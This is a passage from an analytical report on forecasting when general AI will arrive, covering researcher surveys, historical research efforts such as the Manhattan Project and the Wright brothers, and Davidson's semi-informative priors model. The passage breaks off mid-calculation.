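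The choice between acceptable risk and direct pursuit of AGI is harder to interpret, because the two are compatible. A company can pursue AGI directly and also promise that the result will be safe. A respondent who put safety and usefulness first may still have expected AGI to arrive, or even been working on it.

### Forecasts that keep getting earlier

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers four times about when machines will match people. Its main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is a stricter standard than most definitions of general AI, so a researcher could expect general AI well before the dates in the table. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates come from the Hungarian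 business news site Portfolio, in its article on the latest survey, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | Year by which the chance reaches 50% | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. The respondents had therefore not seen any of the models released in 2025 or 2026.

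The expected date barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between those last two. But the pool of respondents also changed. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first two surveys went to researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, so some of the jump could be due to the different sample rather than researchers changing their minds. The further five-year shift in 2024 is harder to explain this way.

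The forecast date has moved earlier in every new survey. If researchers had fully used the evidence they had, surprises should push their forecasts later about as often as earlier. Three shifts in the same direction could be chance, but they are a reason to suspect that the date will move earlier again in the next survey.

A 50% date also doesn't show the chance of a much earlier arrival. The combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, four years later. A town with a 10% chance of a serious flood within four years would not put off building defences because the most likely date was decades away. The argument for reassurance depends on early arrival being very unlikely, and these researchers did not say that it was.

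### Two questions, 56 years apart

The wording of a question can change the forecast by decades. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation. In 2024 the 50% date for every occupation was 2098, compared with 2042 for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. The two answers conflict, and according to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people picture a robot surgeon or priest when asked about occupations, but think of the kind of benchmark that AI keeps beating when asked about tasks.

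People can therefore quote 2098 to argue that general AI is far off, or 2042 to argue that it is near. Both dates have moved earlier, and that shift is better evidence than either date. The date for occupations, for example, was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

In the 2024 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% the year before. The average was 18.3%, because some people gave very high numbers. AI Impacts asked three versions of this question, and the average across all three was almost the same, at 18.2%, so small changes in wording evidently mattered much less here than they did for dates.

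O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities because it treats them as having special access to the future. In the summer of 2024 they instead asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, and another 4% were about keeping AI under control and in line with human values.

These results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe one day and still worry most about the fake videos already on the internet. The 3.4% is also less small relative to the other answers, which O'Donovan and colleagues sorted into about 50 categories. The most common worry, malicious use, made up only 10.6%. Their result is good evidence that catastrophe is not most researchers' main concern, but weak evidence that they think it unlikely.

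### Who replies

Most people who receive these surveys don't answer. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues the year before. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. About half of those who answered the question on catastrophe gave it at least a 10% chance. That is roughly 760 people, or 4% of the addresses.

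O’Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers to take their survey and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the number invited. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes people who started the survey but didn't finish it.

A low response rate doesn't skew a survey's results if the people who reply have similar views to those who don't. In 2023 AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That check is useful, but it can only compare facts known about everyone, which don't include the opinions of people who ignored the survey.

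It is hard to say which way the bias runs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People worried about AI may also be keener to answer questions about catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored an invitation to the 2023 survey. She said in *Scientific American*'s *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she generally doesn't reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She also complained that AI Impacts had left out the leading AI ethics conferences.

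The staff of the leading companies are probably the missing group that matters most for general AI. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample included too few of them because their employers publish less and less at the venues it drew on. Most respondents to the UCL and AAAI surveys worked in universities or other research organisations. Company researchers have seen the newest models and unpublished experimental results, but they also own shares that rise in value if general AI seems close. Including more of them would add information to a survey without necessarily reducing its bias.

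### Why many researchers were not worried

In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents how far people's concerns about AI came from misunderstanding AI research. Most of the 118 who answered thought that misunderstandings played a large part, and 74 explained what they had in mind. Grace (2017) grouped their comments and thought that the three categories she listed first expressed much the same view:

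1. The impressive examples that outsiders see make up a large fraction of everything AI can do.
2. AI often fails at slight variations on those examples, and it can only handle problems that people have specified very precisely.
3. Nobody knows how to make general AI, and human-level AI would have to be general.
4. Human-level AI is therefore extremely far away.

This is close to the Motherboard writer's argument, but without the claim that almost nobody was trying to build general AI. The researchers' view, as Grace reconstructed it, depends on the difficulty of the problem, so doubling the number of people working on general AI would not have refuted it.

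Grace wrote in response that if machine learning researchers disagreed with her about the state of the art, it would be "truly shocking" if she were right, and she concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. But she suspected that some respondents had misread the people they were criticising. Her impression was that AI researchers often take for granted that nobody should worry about something decades before it happens, so when they meet someone who is worried, they assume that person expects dangerous AI soon, though the disagreement may actually be about how early to prepare.

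The second point on the list was a fair description of most systems in 2016. It is less accurate now, because language models can handle loosely worded requests on subjects that nobody specified in advance. The third point has held up better, at least as a statement about what researchers agree on.

Many researchers also know little about AI outside their own specialty. An expert on medical imaging can explain why a program misses a tumour without knowing much about how language models learn to reason. AI research is now so large that even people in closely related areas can be unfamiliar with each other's results. In its chapter on reasoning, AAAI questioned whether respondents realised that formal reasoning programs, which prove their answers correct, already perform far beyond human level in some applications.

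The surveys also include people who don't build AI. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, and a quarter of their respondents said their jobs did not mostly involve AI. Such people may know a lot about AI's effects, but they have no particular advantage in predicting when general AI will arrive.

Even specialists can be badly surprised. According to the chapter on ethics and safety in AAAI's report, most AI researchers five years earlier would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system's behaviour with instructions in plain English. Nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of general AI, because it can happen only once.

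### Forecasts against recent progress

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting other events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median estimate of the chance that it does was 80%, so the experts' forecast works out at roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

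The institute's definition requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also asked whether most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, and reaching that agreement could take longer than building AGI. Partly for these reasons, the 2050 date is not a sign that experts have become more sceptical since AI Impacts' respondents chose 2042.

The same survey, from April and May 2026, asked about METR's time horizon, which measures the software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave it a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030.

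These forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The horizon would more than double in about eight months, then take at least three years to grow by a slightly larger factor. The superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours by 2028, and the public not until 2037. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

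This makes dates like 2050 less reassuring, though it doesn't show how much earlier the right date would be. Software tasks are unusually easy to check, so AI could improve quickly at them while remaining poor at work where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one. Still, experts who underestimate progress over the next few months are unlikely to be a reliable source of reassurance about the next few decades.

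### What researchers want and what they work on

Researchers generally favour more attention to safety. In 2019, a strong majority of the 524 respondents to Zhang and colleagues' follow-up to the first AI Impacts survey, which reworded many of the questions, thought that safety research should have priority. In AAAI's survey, 58% of those who answered on ethics and safety were concerned about a lack of resources for research on AI ethics. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

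Researchers who say that safety deserves more effort don't necessarily work on it, since switching to it can mean losing a grant or a job. One respondent to AAAI's survey complained that students graduate and "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now". Likewise, the 23% who preferred pursuing AGI directly may have been working on something else, such as hospital scheduling, and some of the other 77% may have been training language models at a company whose stated goal is AGI.

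Researchers also have limited control over the field's direction. A majority of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI research priorities. Researchers could therefore show little enthusiasm for general AI in a poll even if a few companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on it.

### Large budgets for doubtful methods

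AAAI's result allows a new version of the argument for reassurance. The effort is no longer small, but most of it may be going into methods that three quarters of researchers expect to fail. If they are right, the larger budget is no reason for greater worry.

The survey alone doesn't support that conclusion, because people who think an outcome is unlikely may still give it a real chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 76% who were doubtful each gave scaling a 10% chance of producing AGI, and the other 24% gave it a 60% chance. The average would be 22%. Most people who thought AGI could be very dangerous would not be reassured by those odds.

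The question was also about scaling, and companies do more than scale. OpenAI's large budget for experiments, for example, pays for the search for better methods. Language models already use calculators and databases as tools. A company that connects a language model to a program for formal logical reasoning has added the kind of symbolic technique that many AAAI respondents thought necessary. Respondents would disagree about whether that is a new approach or an extension of the current one.

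Researchers can doubt scaling and still expect AGI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the survey didn't define AGI or ask when it would come. Russell, who contributed to AAAI's report, criticised "the vast investments in scaling" (*New Scientist*, quoted by TechSpot), but he wants people to start preparing for general AI now.

Researchers' doubts deserve some weight because researchers know the weaknesses of current systems well, and many have less financial interest in success than the companies do. But university researchers have less access to the largest computers, and they answered AAAI's survey by early 2025, before language models improved a great deal further. Their doubts are a modest reason to expect general AI later than the companies do, but they are not evidence that hardly anyone is trying to build it.

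## Historical cases of small and large research efforts

The Motherboard writer thought that general AI would take thousands of researchers and decades of dedicated work. The best way to test this kind of claim is to look at the size and length of earlier research efforts. Some succeeded with a handful of people, soon after experts had called their goal impossible or very distant, while others still haven't succeeded after 70 years of well-funded work.

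### The nuclear chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford laid the experimental foundations of nuclear physics with equipment worth "a few thousand dollars at most", according to Andrade's *Rutherford and the Nature of the Atom* (1964). In a speech in Leicester on 11 September 1933, he said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine", according to Today in Science History.

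Rutherford knew how much energy the nucleus held. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that he feared people might release it before they had learned to live in peace. In the speech he was discussing a particular method, firing protons at atoms with a new accelerator. *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, compares this to making antimatter at CERN and burning it as fuel, since both use far more energy than they release. In a fuller version of the remark, he limited it to "the means at present at our disposal".

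Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just moved to London, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of other means. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus doesn't repel it. If a neutron could break up a nucleus and release two more neutrons, those could break up two more nuclei, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be more than a million billion billion neutrons, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

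According to AI Impacts, Szilard had patented the chain reaction and foreseen its use in explosives by 1934, and by 1936 he had persuaded the British military to keep the patent secret. But he couldn't find an element that worked, and in December 1938 he told the Admiralty that it no longer needed to keep the secret. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Hahn and Strassmann had been trying to identify the substances that uranium turned into, and none of the four had been looking for a source of power.

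Even then, the people closest to the work had doubts. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay on how hard it is to foresee inventions, Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that when Fermi called a 10% chance remote, another physicist, Isidor Rabi, objected that it wasn't remote "if it means that we may die of it".

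Physics World's *Leo Szilard* describes how Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. The American government's first contribution was $6,000. On 2 December 1942, Fermi started the first reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago, with about 50 people present. By mid-1944, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts its total cost at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

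Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took only about 4% of the Manhattan Project's money. More than 80% went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium. At its peak, the project used 40,000 person-years of labour about every four months. That is the illustrative total for the Motherboard writer's "thousands" and "decades". The writer would have been right that success took thousands of people, but not that it took decades, since it came less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

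Ord (2022) studied the development of the atomic bomb for lessons about AI, but warns that events might not turn out the same way again. He suggests reading this history as another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can alert people to dangers but isn't a map.

### The Wright brothers and Samuel Langley

In 1898 the US War Department gave Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build an aircraft that could carry a person. He was a sensible choice, because his unmanned steam-powered model had flown more than half a mile two years earlier. But the full-size machine fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on 8 December.

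Nine days later, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. They owned a bicycle shop in Ohio and had spent about $1,000 of their own money. Their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built the engine.

Langley had the better engine, with about 52 horsepower to the Wrights' 12. The brothers had worked harder on how to balance and steer an aircraft. They had made hundreds of practice flights in gliders and tested about 200 wing shapes in a small wind tunnel. Langley's money had paid for more power, but he also needed a better way to control the aircraft.

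The Wright brothers built on earlier work. In 1899 Wilbur asked the Smithsonian for its publications on flight, and the brothers studied the work of Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who had died in a glider crash in 1896. Even so, according to Yudkowsky's essay, Wilbur told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away. Yudkowsky also writes that some respected intellectuals were still calling it impossible four years after the Wrights had done it, because news travelled slowly.

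In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts argues that the first version of an invention is nearly always too poor to be of much use. The longest flight at Kitty Hawk, for example, lasted 59 seconds. To make something work at all, an inventor has to neglect almost everything else. Korzekwa treats the atomic bomb as the clearest exception. Its materials were so scarce, and its builders in such a hurry, that they had to solve many practical problems before their first test.

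Flight also took far fewer people to develop than the bomb did. By 1905 the Wrights could fly 24 miles without landing. Large budgets came later, when governments wanted air forces. In 1917 the US Congress voted $640 million for military aviation, thousands of times what Langley and the Wrights had spent combined.

### From photographs and translation to GPT

AI also has examples of small teams. The table lists five systems from the development of today's language models. Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the network's size.

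| System | Year | Authors of the paper | Parameters | What they wanted it to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | 60 million | Recognise objects in photographs |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | 213 million | Translate |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 4 | 117 million | Learn language tasks from fewer labelled examples |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 6 | 1.5 billion | Do many tasks without separate training for each |
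| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | 175 billion | Pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and trained it in less than a week on two gaming graphics cards. In a contest to label photographs, the correct label was missing from its five best guesses about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. By Grace's measure, this result was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, but it led many researchers to switch to neural networks. Google bought the three researchers' company the next year.

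The transformer came from a problem in translation. Earlier neural networks processed a sentence word by word and compressed its meaning into one list of numbers, so they lost details from long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced a technique, now called attention, that let the program use all the original words and give more weight to the relevant ones. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, built the transformer, a translation system that kept attention and dropped the word-by-word processing. It could process all the words of a sentence at once during training, which suited graphics chips. The largest version trained in three and a half days on eight of these chips.

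In 2015, Ng used machine translation to show how far away human-level AI was, and said that reaching it would need significantly different algorithms. Two years later, translation researchers produced the transformer, the algorithm behind today's most general systems. Ng may have been right that the field lacked an important idea, but working on a narrow problem was a good way to find it.

OpenAI, unlike the translation researchers, was openly trying to build general AI. Alec Radford and three colleagues there trained a transformer to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then adjusted it for tasks such as answering questions. The result, GPT-1, set records on nine of the 12 tasks they tried. The GPT-2 paper was more explicit about generality, describing existing systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and saying that the researchers wanted to move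 toward more general ones. By then, the main parts of the method already existed.

This is strong evidence of spillover, some of it from Google Brain, which Fitzgerald and colleagues had left off their list because they considered it too narrow. OpenAI might have managed without the transformer. In 2017, Radford and two colleagues trained an older kind of network on Amazon reviews and found that it had learned to distinguish praise from complaint. But older networks were harder to train at scale, so progress would probably have been slower.

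Most narrow research doesn't have this effect. Yudkowsky points out that Deep Blue, for example, relied on techniques that were hard to use outside chess. But attention turned out to be useful for many things besides translation, including images and computer code.

The short lists of authors also leave out many people who contributed. Tens of thousands of online workers had labelled the photographs for the contest that AlexNet won, and video game players had paid for the development of graphics chips. A few people could take the last step quickly because many others had already supplied the data, chips and theory.

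The effort grew as the models became useful. More than 200 people contributed to GPT-4 in 2023, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it cost over $100 million. Researchers still disagree about whether language models will become general AI, so we can't infer from them how many people general AI would take. But research on translation helped produce much more general systems, and the effort went from four authors to a major industry within a few years.

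### Large efforts that fell short

Nuclear fusion research also began with a small team. In 1934 Rutherford and two colleagues at Cambridge fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen. Governments began large programmes to generate power from fusion in the early 1950s, and in 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control it within two decades.

No fusion power station has yet supplied electricity to the public. Atomic nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so to fuse them, a reactor on Earth has to heat its fuel to more than 100 million degrees and keep it together. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. But the lasers used about 300 megajoules of electricity, so the fusion energy was only about 1% of the energy put in. ITER, an experimental reactor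 that more than 30 countries are building in France, will cost over €20 billion and isn't expected to use its full fuel mixture until 2039.

Supporters of fusion can answer that governments never tried hard enough. In 1976 American officials estimated that the largest of several possible budgets would produce a demonstration plant around 1990, and that the smallest never would. Actual spending later fell well below the smallest budget.

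Cyc is a closer comparison with general AI. In 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to give a computer common sense by having people write it down as logical rules. For example, from the rule that nobody can be in two places at once and the fact that Maria was in Dallas at noon, a program can infer that she wasn't in Boston then. In 1986 Lenat estimated that common sense would take at least 250,000 rules. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc had tens of millions of rules and facts, and some businesses used it, but it had not become a general reasoner.

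Cyc took something like 2,000 person-years, or about 50 people a year for four decades. That is a twentieth of 40,000 person-years, so we can't tell from Cyc what thousands of people would have achieved with the same method. But the project aimed directly at general reasoning for 33 years before the transformer, and it has influenced general-purpose AI much less than the transformer has, which eight people developed while working on translation.

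The Human Brain Project began in 2013, received about €600 million of the roughly €1 billion planned, and employed more than 500 scientists. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its goals and management, and the project's leadership changed soon afterwards. When the project ended in 2023, it had produced detailed brain maps and research software, but no simulation of a whole human brain.

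Many of its scientists were more interested in medicine or basic neuroscience than in building intelligent machines, so the project was only partly an attempt at general AI. It is better evidence that an organisation can hire hundreds of people before anyone knows how to do what it has promised.

### Discoveries and working products

The claim that success takes many people over many years conflates the number of people needed to make the key discovery with the number needed to turn it into something that works.

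Small groups have often made the initial discovery, sometimes while they were looking for something else. Money can help by paying for more people to search, but they may still not know where to look. The amount of work needed after a discovery depends heavily on the technology. The Wright brothers could build and crash gliders cheaply, so they could learn by trial and error. Uranium was far too scarce for the physicists developing the atomic bomb to work this way, and they needed huge factories before they could test a single bomb. Physicists have known how to make nuclei fuse since 1934, but engineers are still trying to build a fusion power station.

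Nobody knows how much discovery general AI still requires. If researchers already have the main ideas, today's effort resembles the Manhattan Project in 1943, and the large number of people working on it is a reason to expect results. If an essential idea is missing, a few people may find it next year or nobody may find it for decades, and the number of researchers is little help in predicting which will happen.

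Korzekwa suggests looking at the kind of disagreement among experts. He thinks major advances usually come from researchers who are uncertain about details but agree on the outline of the problem. For instance, the researchers who developed penicillin into a medicine argued about how stable it was but agreed that the mould made a substance that stopped bacteria. He concedes that flight may be a counterexample, because almost everyone seems to have been confused about it in 1903. AI researchers disagree about whether human-level reasoning needs explicit logic and whether a machine needs a body. These disagreements sound more like confusion than the arguments over penicillin did.

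A slow second stage would give people time to react if they could see it, but in the 1940s most people couldn't. Yudkowsky points out that much of the world first learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Large AI companies already have the staff and chips for development, so a small group's discovery could lead to a working product much faster than the discovery of fission led to a bomb.

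### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts looked for cases in which a technology suddenly moved far ahead of its past trend. Its researchers extended each trend forward to work out how many years of ordinary progress each jump equaled. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and an invention raised it by 120 units, the jump would equal 120 years of progress.

Grace reports that ten events in 38 trends were clear jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. One was the development of nuclear weapons. Explosive power per unit of weight, relative to TNT, had risen from about 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs raised it to about 4,500. But the bombs did not clearly provide more explosive power per dollar than ordinary explosives, so the size of a jump depends on what people measure.

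Another of the ten was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, which was about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. When one could, the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped, because it reflected all those years of progress at once. Someone could have foreseen this by following aviation, but not by comparing only ships. General AI could be similar if systems improve steadily at many tasks but can't replace a worker until they become reliable enough to finish the whole job.

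About a third of the trends had at least one large jump. This exaggerates how common jumps are because the researchers began by looking for likely examples, as AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* explains. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had shown a big jump and guessed that about four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. His sample was fairer, but he judged each technology more quickly and admitted that his interest in jumps might have led him to see too many.

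One commenter objected that researchers can make almost anything look gradual in hindsight if they choose the right graph, and thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. Other readers argued about GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as Microsoft's largest model from a few months before. One thought OpenAI had merely spent more money to follow a trend it already understood.

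If that is right, a jump in results can come from a jump in effort. Grace lists the Manhattan Project's enormous budget among the features that might explain the bomb's sudden arrival. So a field with little funding could progress slowly and then speed up when money arrives. But she leaves open whether jumps are more common where people have been making less effort, which is the question that matters most here. The two AI trends her project studied, in chess and image recognition, were fairly smooth.

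### The projects nobody remembers

All these lists suffer from selection bias. People remember the Wrights because they succeeded, and have forgotten most of the other inventors who built flying machines in sheds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 teams of five people each have a 1% chance of success, and 20 projects of 1,000 people each have a 50% chance. We would expect ten small teams and ten large projects to succeed. A history of the successes would make the two approaches look equally promising, though each large project was 50 times as likely to succeed as each small team.

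The small successes are still relevant despite the bias. For someone worried about a surprise, it matters more that ten small teams succeeded than that 990 failed. The small teams also had 5,000 people in total, compared with 20,000 on the large projects, so they produced four times as many successes per person. A single small success disproves the claim that a discovery must take thousands of people, but it doesn't show how likely the next small team is to succeed.

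Selection bias also distorts the comparison in the other direction. When a large project fails, it leaves official reports, angry letters and half-built machines, so people remember the Human Brain Project but not the small companies that failed in the same years.

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk, looked for the best examples of fast and dramatic technological progress. Even those took more than 50 years on average to reach a milestone. He added that his list left out the many projects that failed.

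Old predictions need the same caution. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared them to forecasting how many rolls a 20-sided die will take to land on 1. The average is 20, and that is still the correct forecast just before the roll that lands on 1. Likewise, if an invention has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is 50 years, however long people have already waited. If 100 inventors each predicted "fifty years" for a different invention of this kind, all of their forecasts could be good. About four of the inventions would still arrive within two years, and historians would quote those four inventors as examples of how wrong experts can be.

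Wilbur Wright's remark is therefore weak evidence that experts are usually too pessimistic, and Bhabha was much too optimistic about fusion. Yudkowsky argues that experts can't tell from their own sense of difficulty whether success is two years away or 50, and that outsiders know even less than the leading team. He doesn't claim that inventions always come early. The stories of Fermi and the Wrights support his argument, which is equally a reason to distrust confident claims that general AI is far away and confident claims that it is near.

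In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Grace mainly disputes Yudkowsky's account of how people respond to danger. He thinks no event before general AI will make it socially acceptable for everyone to act. She says people rarely wait for one unmistakable signal, and instead respond as evidence builds and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, as Szilard did when he asked for secrecy years before anyone knew uranium could split. A commenter on her essay doubted that this works well enough, citing the COVID-19 pandemic.

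The best protection against selection bias is a list made before the results were known, such as Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 list of 72 projects. DeepMind and OpenAI, which have since become leading developers of general-purpose AI, were both among the four projects rated large on that list. No small project on it has had a comparable effect so far. But an organisation's size can be a poor guide to how many people made a discovery. Four people wrote the GPT-1 paper, working at OpenAI and using its money and computers.

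## Models that turn research effort into a forecast

If people knew that general AI would take 40,000 person-years of work, they could divide that total by the number of researchers to estimate when it will arrive. But nobody knows how much work it will take, and past inventions have taken anything from a few person-years to many thousands.

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, forecasts the arrival of general AI from how much research has been done without producing it. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Every year since, this person has heard how much AI research was under way and whether anyone had built general AI, but nothing else about the research's results. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to general AI arriving by the end of 2036, given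 that it hadn't arrived by the end of 2020. By general AI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

### Laplace's rule

Davidson began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Laplace's answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary earlier days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without. After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

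For general AI, each year of research is a trial, and by 2020 there had been 64 failures. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure makes one success in 66 trials, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. If that year fails too, the chance for the year after is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years up to 2036 fail is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

That leaves a 20% chance of general AI by 2036.

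Davidson thought this was much too high. Someone who applied the rule in 1956, before any failures, would have given general AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The 20% figure has the same fault, because the rule counts only the failures since 1956 as a reason for doubt.

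The rule's answer also depends on how long a trial is. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule but let the forecaster choose four inputs:

- **First-trial probability:** the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets this at 1/2.
- **Virtual successes:** the number of imaginary successes, which controls how slowly the forecaster loses hope as failures mount up. Laplace's rule has one.
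- **Start time:** the date from which failures count as evidence.
- **Trial definition:** what counts as one attempt, such as a year of research or a certain increase in effort.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). With one virtual success, a chance that starts at 1/100 falls to 1/200 after 100 failures, but with ten it falls only to 1/110. Davidson preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

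His central estimate for calendar years has a first-trial probability of 1/300, a 1956 start and one virtual success. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364. The chance that the next 16 years all fail is:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958

The chance of general AI by 2036 is therefore about 4%.

The 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, a drop of less than a fifth. A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 50% chance of success within 299 years, so 64 years without success should not surprise anyone who started with that expectation. Davidson concluded that failure so far is not strong evidence against general AI arriving soon. To get a very low probability from his model, a sceptic must have expected from the outset that general AI would take many centuries.

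| First-trial probability | Chance of success in the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, after failure to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.5% |

Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing general AI with other kinds of achievement. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had worked toward, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list contained only successes, and general AI might be unusually hard, he reduced the chance of success within a century to 25%, which gives 1/300. He also considered how often a technology transforms work and society, which suggested an upper limit of 1/130. He made another comparison with well-known mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. He considered all these arguments fairly weak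 and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

The start time matters because almost nobody may have been trying to build general AI for most of the period since 1956. If so, the lack of success is weak evidence that the problem is hard, and a sceptic can't give full weight to both the small effort and the lack of success. Davidson also tried starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. This raised the chance of general AI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%, but with a first-trial probability of 1/100 the chance rose from 8.9% to 12%.

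### Why growth matters more than size

Calendar years are a crude way to count trials, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1956. So Davidson ran the model again, counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years to date as one trial. An increase from 100 researcher-years to 101 is one trial, and so is an increase from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000.

Davidson used percentages because he didn't know even roughly how much effort general AI would take. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success, someone watching a field grow exponentially would place most of the chance of success in a particular few decades. He thought nobody knew enough to be that specific. The same person would also be as hopeful as ever about the next year, even after 1,000 years of growing effort without success.

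Davidson then needed to know how fast a typical field grows. The number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades, and he assumed that the number of AI researchers was growing at the same rate. A field growing at 11% passes through 1% increases about two and a half times as fast as one growing at 4.3%. The 64 years up to 2020 therefore count as about 159 ordinary years of research, and the next 16 as about 40. A simplified version of his calculation, with the same first-trial probability of 1/300, gives:

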